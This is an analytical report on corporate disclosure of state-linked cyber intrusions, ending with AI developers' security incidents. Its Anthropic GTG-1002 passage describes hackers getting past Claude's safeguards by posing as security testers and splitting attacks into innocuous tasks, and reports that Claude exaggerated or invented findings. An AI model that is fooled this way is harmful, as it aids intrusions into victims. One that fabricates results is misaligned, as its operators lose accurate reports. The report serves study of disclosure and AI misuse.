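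Ashdown's *Hack reveals wider campaign by foreign intelligence service* described how FireEye's investigation then exposed the SolarWinds campaign, which had reached US government networks and companies around the world. This greatly benefited the public, but the benefit came from FireEye's work detecting and investigating the intrusion. FireEye could have given the same findings to the government privately.

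Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their traffic, had less need to tell anyone. The hackers reached no customer data or systems, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. They got in with credentials stolen in October 2023 from Okta, which manages logins for other firms. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after that theft but missed four, which it wrongly believed were unused. It detected the hackers through an automated alert on 23 November, and their last activity was the next day.

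The hackers had looked at 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and prepared 76 for download. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether they had taken those 76, so it assumed they had. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials and sent equipment from a data centre in São Paulo back to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong with the equipment, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

Cloudflare waited to publish until CrowdStrike, the security firm it had hired to check its work, finished on 31 January. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare Atlassian server hacked by suspected nation-state attacker* (2024) reported the news the next day. Cloudflare admitted its mistake and listed the hackers' internet addresses so that Okta's other customers could search their own logs. It also presented the outcome as "the promise of a Zero Trust architecture", meaning a network that checks every request instead of trusting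 whoever is already inside. Cloudflare sells Zero Trust products, and a company has less to lose by announcing an attack it largely defeated.

F5, which sells products that manage and protect traffic to other firms' applications, had a more serious intrusion. It reported in its Form 8-K of 15 October 2025 that the hackers had long-term access to the systems where it develops one of those products, BIG-IP. They took parts of the source code and information about flaws F5 was still working on. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among them and no attacks that used them. Some of the stolen files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

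F5 had learned of the intrusion 67 days before disclosing it. The rule behind Item 1.05 lets a company postpone its report if the US Attorney General decides that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September. F5 did not explain the grounds, but CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributed the delay to law enforcement considerations. The hackers' knowledge of unfixed flaws would have been a good reason to wait until F5 could fix them.

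But the government's approval explains only the second half of the wait, because F5 had already known about the intrusion for 34 days when the approval came. F5 may not yet have decided that the intrusion was material, which is the decision that starts the four-day filing deadline. It maintained that it filed on time, but outsiders can't check this. F5's shares fell 5% on the day of the filing, according to *F5 stock falls after disclosure of nation-state cyberattack* (2025).

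### Yahoo and the bug database

The best account of Yahoo's silence is the SEC's April 2018 order, which Yahoo, by then renamed Altaba, attached to a securities filing (Altaba 2018). By December 2014 Yahoo's security team had concluded that hackers had copied the personal data of at least 108 million users, and probably of all its billions of users. The data included phone numbers, scrambled ("hashed") passwords and the answers to security questions. Within days the head of security told senior managers and in-house lawyers, who did not tell the company's auditors or outside lawyers. In its reports to investors, Yahoo continued to describe a data breach as something that might happen.

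Yahoo notified only 26 of the affected users, whom the hackers had singled out because of their connections to Russia, and did not tell the public. US prosecutors later alleged that the hackers had used the stolen data to forge login cookies, much as Storm-0558 forged tokens, and had opened at least 6,500 accounts. In December 2015 Yahoo began warning individual users when it strongly suspected that a state had targeted their accounts, and by September 2016 it had warned about 10,000. Throughout that period it kept quiet about the stolen database.

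In mid-2016 the telecommunications company Verizon was negotiating to buy Yahoo's main business for $4.8 billion and asked Yahoo about past breaches. Yahoo gave it a spreadsheet listing four minor ones. By June a new head of security had concluded that state hackers had probably stolen the entire database, and had told at least one senior manager. Yahoo nevertheless signed a contract in July stating that it knew of no serious breach.

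News of the breach was getting out before Yahoo disclosed it. In August a hacker who used the name "Peace" claimed to have data on 200 million Yahoo accounts (KQED). On 22 September the news site Recode reported that Yahoo was about to announce a huge breach, and Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Suffered a Massive Data Breach* (2016) relayed the story. Yahoo announced the breach a few hours later and said it affected at least 500 million accounts. Its *Notice of Data Breach* attributed the company's knowledge to "a recent investigation", although Yahoo's security team had known about the theft for 21 months.

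In March 2017, U.S. prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two hackers they had allegedly hired, with hacking Yahoo. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, the officers belonged to the unit that was the FBI's contact point in Moscow for cybercrime. The prosecutors also alleged that the hackers had access to Yahoo's network until September 2016, the month Yahoo announced the breach. If so, they still had access throughout the time Yahoo kept silent.

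Verizon cut its price for Yahoo by $350 million. The SEC found that Yahoo had negligently misled investors and imposed a $35 million penalty, which Yahoo accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, this was the SEC's first enforcement action over the disclosure of a breach. Yahoo paid another $80 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Steven Peikin, an SEC enforcement chief, said that the agency does not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosure, but that Yahoo's response had been so lacking that the agency had to act (SEC (2018)).

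Microsoft stayed silent about the breach of its bug database for longer, and this did the company no visible harm. In early 2013 a skilled group of hackers broke into several technology companies, including Apple, Facebook and Twitter. On 22 February, after the others had made the news, Microsoft confirmed "a similar security intrusion" that had infected a small number of its computers. It did not mention that the hackers had reached its database of serious unfixed flaws in Windows and other products. Eric Rosenbach, a senior Pentagon cyber official at the time, first heard about the breach from Reuters. He told Menn that the information would have been a "skeleton key" to hundreds of millions of computers.

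The former employees attributed the silence to a study in which Microsoft compared the flaws in the database with attacks on other organisations. Microsoft found that hackers had used some of the same flaws, but concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five thought the study had too little data to settle this, because it relied on automatic crash reports and most sophisticated attacks don't cause a crash. Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months, so customers were at risk when the study began but may have been safe by the time it finished.

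The 2013 hack of Microsoft's bug database is the weakest of the six as a case of state intrusion, because experts disagree about whether any government backed the group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Kept Quiet About 2013 Bug Database Hack* suggested only that the group's skill might indicate some state involvement. In 2015 the Mozilla Foundation, which develops the Firefox browser, discovered that someone had got into a similar database containing ten severe, unfixed flaws and had used one of them against Firefox users. It published the details and urged people to act. Microsoft may have behaved differently because, unlike Mozilla, it had no evidence of harm to its users, though it had no evidence that they were safe either.

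### What separates the two groups

All four companies that disclosed promptly sold security products, while security was not the main business of Yahoo or Microsoft in 2013. This is the clearest division in the table, and it may be because a security company depends on its customers' trust and would lose more than most if they caught it hiding an intrusion. Announcing one also lets it demonstrate its investigators' skill, as FireEye and Cloudflare did. But Google, which was not a security company, disclosed Aurora, and Symantec, which was one, would not confirm an intrusion that same month. Security companies may also disclose more often because they are better at noticing hackers.

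The number of customers at risk does not explain which companies disclosed. Yahoo had 500 million affected accounts and Microsoft's software ran on much of the world's computers, yet both kept quiet. Cloudflare had no affected customers and published an account that takes fourteen minutes to read. The kind of customer may matter more. RSA, FireEye and F5 sold to organisations with security staff, contracts and lawyers, who would ask hard questions if they later traced an attack to a breach the seller had hidden. Most of Yahoo's users were individuals, who had little power to do that. This explains Yahoo's silence better than Microsoft's, because Microsoft had many large customers in 2013.

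Yahoo, Microsoft, RSA and Cloudflare also found their intruders themselves, so no outsider forced the issue by detecting the intrusion first, as the State Department did with Storm-0558. The cases differed in how visible the stolen material would become. Thieves who used RSA's seeds or FireEye's tools would leave traces that led back to the source, and each company could expect someone to trace the theft. Hackers who exploit an unfixed flaw in Windows don't reveal where they learned about it. Yahoo's secret became hard to keep once a hacker claimed to have its users' data.

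The table seems to suggest that changes in the law affected disclosure. Both silences began before Item 1.05 existed. F5 disclosed under the rule after losing much the same kind of information that Microsoft had lost in 2013. The rule probably had a good deal to do with F5's filing, since a company needs a Justice Department delay only if it expects to have to report. But RSA and FireEye disclosed before the rule existed, and Cloudflare reported an intrusion whose effect on its operations it considered "extremely limited". Yahoo did have legal duties, but its managers and lawyers did not properly consider them. The SEC punished it under older rules against misleading investors, and most US states already required companies to notify people after certain thefts of personal data.

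Investors do not seem to have rewarded candour. FireEye's shares fell by up to 9.8% and F5's by 5%, while Yahoo's fell by 3% after two years of silence. But Yahoo's percentage is misleadingly small because it is a share of the whole company's value. The fall cost Yahoo nearly $1.3 billion, which implies that the company was worth about $43 billion, roughly nine times what Verizon had agreed to pay for the business that the hackers had breached. The loss was more than a quarter of Verizon's price.

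### The silences nobody has found

A company that kept silent appears in the table only if its intrusion later became known. Yahoo's became known because of a hacker's boast, a leak to the press and a sale that would have exposed it to the buyer's lawyers. Microsoft's became known because former employees talked, which is also how the press learns of many other cases, including a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI. The table would omit a company whose data never surfaced and whose employees never talked, as well as one that never noticed the hackers.

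Silences that outsiders never learn about can make prompt disclosure look much more common than it is. The table has four prompt disclosures and two silences, so two-thirds of the companies appear to have disclosed promptly. If outsiders eventually learn of one silence in ten, the two known silences imply about twenty in all, and the share that disclosed promptly falls to four in 24, or 17%. If outsiders learn of half, the share is four in eight. Nobody knows how often silences come to light, and the share depends almost entirely on that rate. The table is also a selection of well-known cases, which probably favours companies that made an announcement.

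Operation Aurora is a better guide to the true share, because researchers counted the targets independently and only a few of the 34 or more confirmed an intrusion. Some of the others may have blocked the attack, and the case is from 2010, so it is old, but the result is much closer to 17% than to two-thirds.

The table is also biased because silences take time to come out. Yahoo's lasted 21 months and Microsoft's more than four years. A company that hid an intrusion in 2024 or 2025 could easily still be hiding it, so the absence of recent silences from the table is no evidence that Item 1.05 has ended them. F5 further complicates the count because in late September 2025 it had not yet disclosed its intrusion, and it had the government's permission to stay silent.

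Six cases therefore can't show which factor matters most, especially since the factors overlap. RSA and FireEye, for example, both sold security to organisations and lost things that thieves could use against those customers, so several explanations fit their decisions equally well. But RSA and FireEye do show that a company may disclose without a rule like Item 1.05, and Yahoo shows that a company may not disclose even when hundreds of millions of people are harmed.

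## What makes a company disclose, according to the evidence?

Researchers have also studied hundreds of breaches beyond those six cases and run experiments on how people react when a company explains a breach. A simple model of how a company decides whether to disclose makes their findings easier to compare.

### The decision as a sum

Suppose a company finds an intrusion that no outsider knows about. Let C be the cost of announcing it now, in lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment, and let B be the benefit, such as goodwill. If the company says nothing, it loses nothing unless the secret comes out. Let p be the chance of that, and E the cost of exposure, which is usually higher than C because the company then has to answer for its silence as well as the breach. A company that weighs only its own interest discloses when

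C − B < p × E

The cost of removing the hackers and repairing the network doesn't appear, because the company pays it either way.

With the invented figures C = 100, B = 20 and E = 300, announcing costs a net 80, while hiding costs 300 if the secret comes out. The two options are equally bad when p, the chance of exposure, is 80/300, or about 27%. A company that puts p at 20% expects hiding to cost 60 and keeps quiet, while one that puts it at 40% expects hiding to cost 120 and announces.

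If B is larger than C, the company discloses the intrusion even when nobody could find out. Cloudflare, which had largely defeated its attackers, may have been close to this case. If E is smaller than C − B, the company stays silent even when exposure is certain. Microsoft's silence about its bug database looks a little like this in hindsight, because the exposure did it no visible harm.

The chance of exposure also grows with time. If a secret has a 10% chance of coming out each year (another invented figure), it has a 27% chance of coming out within three years, just above the threshold in the example. An executive who expects to leave after two years faces only a 19% chance of exposure before then, so may decide differently from a founder who plans to stay.

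That suggests the model leaves out the particular people who make the decision. Brin and Page could act on their convictions because they controlled Google's shareholder votes. Managers can also gain personally from silence. The accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on news of a withheld attack when the duty to disclose depended on their own judgement, and were less likely to when state law clearly required a report. The duty under Item 1.05 also depends on judgement, because it applies only to material incidents.

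The model also leaves out any duty to users. Harm to them counts only if they sue, leave or complain loudly enough to affect C or E. A company that felt bound to warn people would sometimes disclose even when the calculation favoured silence. Telling victims privately doesn't avoid the problem either, since each additional person who knows raises p.

Law can affect disclosure in two ways. A penalty for concealment raises E, but a company that counts the penalty as one more factor in its calculation may still decide to risk it. A company may instead treat the law as binding and comply without making the calculation.

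### Hidden breaches and share prices

The same three researchers had earlier estimated how much companies hide, and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). They argue that investors hardly mark down a silent company's shares, because most silent companies have suffered no serious attack. If investors knew that a company was withholding bad news, they would assume the worst and sell, and the company would do better to tell them. Since they usually don't know, the researchers predict that managers will disclose mild breaches, which have little effect on the share price, and hide severe ones.

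The study tested this on 276 incidents at 156 listed US companies from 2010 to 2015. In 143 cases the company announced the attack before or at the same time as outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed the attack. In the remaining 86 the company dismissed the incident as immaterial or ignored the reports.

| Share price change, relative to the market | Company disclosed | Company withheld, outsiders revealed |
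|---|---|---|
| Within three days | −0.3% | −1.5% |
| Within a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |

The fall after a hidden attack comes to light reflects both the damage from the attack and the punishment for hiding it. In 38 incidents, the company had put a dollar figure on the damage. After controlling for that figure, withholding was still associated with an extra fall of about 2.3%, though the result was only weakly significant. In the model's terms, E seems to be larger than C.

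They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose, and got about 40% by doubling the 0.72% monthly fall and dividing by 3.56%. The doubling assumes that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the worst loss companies would announce, so that the average is half the maximum. Other versions of the calculation give 20% to 69%. The 40% measures what investors already suspect, so it shouldn't be read as a real-world value of p. The theory behind it assumes that outsiders can never discover what a manager hides.

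A more basic problem with the comparison is that outsiders probably notice severe attacks more often than mild ones. The hidden attacks that come to light would therefore look severe even if companies hid mild and severe ones at the same rate.

Their comparison of the companies is less open to this objection. Companies that disclosed attacks had about 14 analysts following them on average, compared with 10 for companies that withheld them, which suggests that closely watched companies hide less. Companies that withheld attacks had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Notification laws also seem to have helped somewhat. Companies incorporated in states that required them to notify the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, while companies incorporated elsewhere withheld 19%. The difference is barely statistically significant, and state of incorporation is a rough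 measure of which laws applied, since breach laws usually protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated.

The researchers suspect that companies which call an attack immaterial are often really afraid of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet high-tech companies, which they treated as the likeliest to face lawsuits, made up 22% of those that disclosed and only 9% of those that withheld. Lawsuits follow exposure too, so the threat of them raises both C and E and could push a company either way. (High-tech companies may also simply be quicker to detect hackers.)

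For state intrusions, p is probably lower than in this sample, because spies have good reason to keep a theft secret. Criminals sell stolen card numbers or boast about them, so someone eventually notices, but a spy who has copied a cabinet secretary's email does neither.

### How much does an announcement cost?

Later work suggests that the average effect on share prices is small and hard to measure. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies from 2012 to 2022. Shares fell by an average of 0.89% over the three days around the first news report, which is statistically significant by the usual tests. But similar companies' shares tend to move together, and shares swing more than usual around big news. After allowing for both, the researchers could not distinguish the fall from chance.

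Data breaches were the exception, with an average fall of about 1.3%. The average loss was $1.9 billion per incident, but the median was $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total. The study mixes companies' own announcements with revelations by others, so it is a poor guide to either C or E. It also excludes companies that provide cybersecurity, so its results are of little use for judging RSA or FireEye.

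Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, looked at company accounts instead. They matched 338 incidents at US companies to similar companies in the same industry without one, and followed both groups from a year before to a year after. The attacked companies spent more, took on more liabilities and earned less, and the effects lasted. The researchers also concluded that companies' public statements reflect only part of these costs.

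This is good evidence that attacks are expensive, but not that disclosing them is. A company has to rebuild its systems whether or not it tells anyone, so the model should leave out most of that spending. The sample also contains only attacks that became public, sorted into data breaches, ransomware (where criminals lock a company's files for payment) and others. These categories do not separate spies from criminals.

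Fear for the share price may still explain why so many victims of Operation Aurora kept quiet, even if an announcement typically costs a large company less than one per cent of its value. The estimates come from companies that chose to announce, presumably because they expected a mild reaction. The companies that stayed silent may have had more to lose.

### Companies as accusers

Announcing an intrusion and naming the country behind it are separate decisions, and researchers have written more about the naming. They have mostly studied governments and security firms that investigate attacks on others. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, argues in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that companies and other private bodies have accused states more consistently than governments have, often faster and in more detail. In *Risky Business When Governments Do Not Attribute State-Sponsored Cyberattacks*,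 published by the Council on Foreign Relations, she points out that this benefits the US government, because a foreign government gets the blame and American officials avoid the diplomatic consequences. The response to Aurora fits that description well. She also warns that relying only on private accusations could cause problems for the US government.

Companies are selective, however, about which states they accuse. Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021) note in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* that American threat-intelligence companies avoid publicly attributing operations to the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations' public tracker lists 22 incidents that the United States at least partly sponsored. American companies could be staying silent out of loyalty or fear of losing government contracts, but they could also lack evidence, since they may see fewer American operations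 among their customers. Companies' public accusations are therefore not a representative sample of state hacking.

Unlike a hired investigator's, a victim's own reputation depends on what the investigation finds. Microsoft is both a victim and an investigator, as FireEye was in 2020.

### Six possible motives

Companies and their critics have proposed six main motives for disclosing a state intrusion. A single announcement can serve all of them, but each would lead a company to behave slightly differently.

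| Motive | Behaviour that would support it | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning others | Publishing details defenders can use, even embarrassing ones | Leaving out how the hackers got in |
| Keeping customers' trust | Telling affected customers first and correcting errors unprompted | Correcting errors only under pressure |
| Getting ahead of exposure | Announcing just after outsiders learn of the intrusion | Announcing when nobody else knows |
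| Excusing the failure | Stressing the attacker's skill and nationality | Admitting an avoidable mistake |
| Influencing policy | Attaching a demand to the announcement | Briefing officials privately and asking for nothing |
| Selling security | Promoting the company's products in the announcement | Disclosing that those products failed |

Warning others is the motive companies most like to give. In the model it is also the weakest motive for a self-interested company, because most of the benefit goes to other people and is not counted in B. Useful technical detail is therefore fairly good evidence that a company had a public-spirited motive, or at least that its engineers had some say. Cloudflare published a list of the hackers' addresses, and Microsoft published the stolen key's fingerprint. Google's 2010 post is much weaker evidence because it left out how the hackers got in.

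Customers' trust matters to a company mainly if customers can leave. One earlier study that Maréchal and colleagues review found that banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost sales. But *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* found that victims' anger fades. Within six months, it found no difference between other Facebook users and those whose data a political consultancy had obtained in the Cambridge Analytica affair. In a follow-up experiment with 653 people, the difficulty of switching to another platform made victims think better of the company, apparently because they adjusted their opinion to the fact that they couldn't realistically leave. On this evidence, a firm that sells to security departments, which can take their contracts elsewhere, has more reason to be candid than a social network.

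Getting ahead of exposure is the easiest motive to check, since it depends on dates. Yahoo announced its breach hours after a press leak. *A framework for effective corporate communication after cyber security incidents* (2020), a review of research and commentary, cites Chen and Jai's argument that people blame a company more when they learn of a breach from the media. Advisers disagree about what to do once the news is out, so a company's choice may depend partly on whose advice it takes. At a security conference in March 2026, Channel Dive (2026) reported, the lawyer Mike Egan said that a company should usually stay quiet if someone else names its attacker first. Brett Callow, who advises victims on communications, replied that somebody else would fill the silence.

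### Does blaming a state help?

Critics most often suspect that companies disclose state intrusions to excuse being breached. Knake (2017) wrote that Equifax, the credit-reporting company, hinted that a state had attacked it while its former chief executive was telling senators that one employee had failed to install a patch. In *Blame game*, an article in The Outline about the breach of the insurer Anthem, a security executive said that blaming a state had almost become an acceptable excuse.

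Experiments give the idea some support. Antonetti and Baghi (2024) ran five in which people judged an organisation's response to a cyberattack. An apology in which the organisation presented itself as a victim worked better than one that accepted responsibility or one that rejected it. Antonetti told Assured (2024) that this approach seems to depend on portraying the attacker as competent. Few attackers sound more competent than a foreign intelligence service, so naming one ought to help.

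That last step is an inference, because the experiments concerned criminals. Research that does involve governments has mostly addressed a different question. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* surveyed Americans on whether they believed an accusation and wanted retaliation, and found that political loyalties affected their answers, especially about Russia. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* adds that when the evidence is uncertain, people rely on what they already think of the suspected country. A company that blames an unpopular government may therefore need less proof to be believed, but people could believe the company without forgiving it.

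Real cases are less encouraging for companies that claim to be victims. *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* (2024) compares successful and unsuccessful responses, and finds that companies in the unsuccessful cases tended to shift blame, pose as victims or fail to notify the authorities. The two findings can both be true, because people in an experiment read only a short scenario, whereas a real company's mistakes usually come out later. Companies with the most to hide may also be the quickest to call themselves victims, in which case the tactic may not have caused the bad outcome. Other experiments on corporate crises suggest that blaming someone else works best when a credible third party has identified the culprit, and backfires when people doubt the company's honesty.

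Egan called it a "misconception" that blaming a government helps. He said customers who had assumed that criminals took their data start to wonder what North Korea wants with it, and the story stays in the news longer. Naming a state can also cost a company money, because some cyber insurance policies exclude acts of war. Egan was reviewing several clients' incidents with those exclusions in mind.

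Blaming a state may excuse a company for being breached, but the company can't count on that, and a careful one would know the risks. The best test of whether companies disclose intrusions to excuse themselves is what they say about their own mistakes. In January 2024 Microsoft stressed that no flaw in its products was to blame, which fits that motive. But it then published how the hackers had used a neglected test account, which the motive doesn't explain.

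### Policy and sales

A company that wants something from government has a reason to disclose an intrusion and name a country. Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* argues that public attribution by states serves different purposes in the short, medium and long term, and the same is probably true of companies. Google's announcement gave Washington an issue to raise with Beijing, and Smith used the 2024 hearing to ask for firmer action against state hackers.

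The timing of a disclosure is only weak evidence of a policy motive, since Congress is nearly always considering some cybersecurity measure. Selective disclosure would be stronger evidence. If a company regularly disclosed intrusions by its government's rivals but never by its government's allies, policy or patriotism would explain that better than a general belief in openness. Outsiders couldn't test this properly without knowing about the intrusions the company hadn't disclosed.

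When a security company discloses its own breach, it might persuade customers that the threat is serious and they need more protection, which raises B, or that its products don't work, which raises C. The fall in FireEye's shares suggests that its investors leaned towards the second view, at least at first. The hope of more sales is therefore a poor explanation for FireEye's announcement and a better one for Cloudflare's, since the attack on Cloudflare had done little damage.

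### Reasons nobody can check

Companies usually explain their disclosures by citing transparency or a wish to help the industry. Outsiders can compare that explanation with what the company published and when, but they don't know how likely managers thought exposure was, if they estimated it, or what the lawyers advised. Microsoft cited legal privilege to withhold some of its reasoning about the crash dump post even from a government board.

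The best evidence of companies' reasoning has come from official investigations and former employees, as in the cases of Yahoo and Microsoft's bug database, where both companies had hidden a breach. Companies that disclose promptly rarely attract inquiries that expose their internal discussions, so outsiders know more about why companies stay silent than about why they disclose.

The most useful comparisons are therefore between one company's actions in different circumstances, such as Google's disclosures in 2010 and 2011, or Microsoft's quick announcement and slow correction in early 2024. They can rule out an explanation the company would prefer people to believe, but they usually leave several others possible.

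## What have frontier AI developers disclosed about state-linked attacks on them?

In 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told its staff about a break-in but kept the news from the public. In 2026 it publicly announced two intrusions and the discovery of a hidden recorder in its offices. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have also publicly accused Chinese companies of copying their models' abilities.

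By December 2026, no frontier AI developer had publicly reported that a state's hackers had broken into its systems to steal a model or its research. Google's 2010 announcement comes closest, but Google wasn't building such models then. Outsiders can't tell whether no state has succeeded or a developer has missed or hidden a theft. The available evidence comes from lesser intrusions, spies' use of AI models against other people, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

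### OpenAI's silence in 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. The public found out in July 2024 from a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Fortune (2024) confirmed the next day that OpenAI had not previously disclosed the breach to the public.

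The Times relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident, who also gave the executives' reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought that national security was not at risk, since they took the hacker for a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to any foreign state.

The first reason fits breach notification laws, which mostly protect personal data, but it leaves out what a foreign state would most want from an AI developer. By that standard, a company would have no reason to disclose that someone had copied its model's weights.

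The second reason depends on an attribution that nobody outside OpenAI could check, and the Times reported no evidence for it. The executives may have been right, but a foreign competitor would be at least as interested as a lone hacker in discussions of how OpenAI's models work. By not calling the FBI, OpenAI also went without help from the agency most likely to recognise a foreign spy.

Some OpenAI employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on preventing harm from future AI systems, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said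 the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

The breach stayed secret for about fifteen months after the staff meeting. Aschenbrenner had already alluded to it on a podcast by then, and telling a whole workforce makes a leak fairly likely. The executives may have thought the breach too minor to announce. Developers rated the danger of theft lower then. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that the company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. Anthropic has since expressed far more alarm about copied models, so a developer would find it harder today to excuse silence by calling a breach minor.

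### Breaches and insiders since then

On 31 March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in Axios, a free library that programmers use to fetch data over the web. Security experts blamed North Korean hackers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. OpenAI was one of many organisations affected. On 10 April it disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated process had downloaded and run the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac applications are genuine.

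OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It also admitted that the root cause was its own misconfiguration, which let the process fetch new code automatically without waiting to see whether it was safe. Insurance Journal (2026) presented the suspected link to North Korea as OpenAI's own statement, but OpenAI did not name a country in its post.

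OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, describes a second intrusion, in which malware in another free library infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories held certificates for signing the company's products. OpenAI had begun adding protections after the Axios incident, but the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI again blamed no state, and this time there is no public sign that one was involved.

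OpenAI published both posts partly because Mac users had to update their applications before a deadline or risk losing them, and it could hardly have asked them to update without explaining why. Both attacks were also already public when OpenAI described its part in them. The admissions of fault are better evidence of candour than the decision to publish, because OpenAI could have told users to update without admitting fault.

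On 30 September OpenAI's security team found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI announced the discovery on 13 October, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). By then the FBI had arrested an OpenAI engineer suspected of spying, who first appeared in court on the day of the announcement. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

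Prosecutors charged the engineer, a Saudi national, with trying to intercept conversations. The reported charge did not include working for a foreign government. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, nevertheless responded by promising to protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats". OpenAI was more careful and described only what it had found. This time it had also gone to the FBI, which made it likely that the story would come out in court.

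The Justice Department also made an earlier insider case public in 2024, when it indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic has made a vaguer disclosure. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors that people using false identities had been applying for jobs there, and that it expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic also warns that state-backed actors could put pressure on existing staff. Companies selling shares to the public have to describe their main risks, so this disclosure wasn't entirely voluntary. In the sentence Constantin quotes, Anthropic didn't say who had sent the applicants or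 whether any had been hired.

### Anthropic and the GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic gave far more detail about a foreign state when an attack involved its product rather than its network. In mid-September 2025 it detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful.

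The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or deciding which data to take.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and contacted the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the hackers. Anthropic had discovered the campaign on its own, and only it could see what the hackers had typed into Claude. Its disclosure was therefore more voluntary than Microsoft's first announcement about Storm-0558, although the notified organisations and authorities could have made the campaign public.

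The report offers little evidence for its attribution. Anthropic had "high confidence" in it, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but did not explain why it blamed China or why it thought the state was behind the group. It listed no internet addresses and named no victims, whereas Microsoft had published the Storm-0558 hackers' addresses and working hours within days of its first announcement. Anthropic said it was sharing the case to help others strengthen their defences, but a security team could not use the report to search its own network for the same hackers. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which allows for a looser tie to the Chinese state than sponsorship.

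Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold evidence back. Explaining how it linked the accounts could help the next group avoid detection, and the victims might not have wanted publicity. But it could still have said what kind of evidence it had, so the request for more proof is fair, even for a reader who thinks the attribution is probably right.

The report also promotes the company. Anthropic called the campaign the first of its kind, argued that Claude's abilities are "crucial for cyber defense" and noted that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. But it also disclosed failures that an advertisement would probably have left out. It said that the hackers had fooled Claude for long enough to launch their attacks, and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have stolen passwords that didn't work.

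Anthropic has continued to report misuse. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in Malpedia's online library of malware reports, lists an earlier Anthropic report from August 2025 and a later one from September 2026. The later report has labels for 37 separate groups. Some of these may not be states, but with so many groups labelled, such reports now seem routine for the company.

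### Accusations of distillation

A competitor distills a model by opening accounts, asking the model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This differs from a state intrusion because the competitor doesn't enter the developer's network or obtain the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models, but it objects when a competitor distills Claude through fraudulent accounts, against its terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want to use it have to get around the restriction.

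In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In late June it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, which Uren (2026) dates to between 22 April and 5 June. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI on 30 September.

| Announced | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
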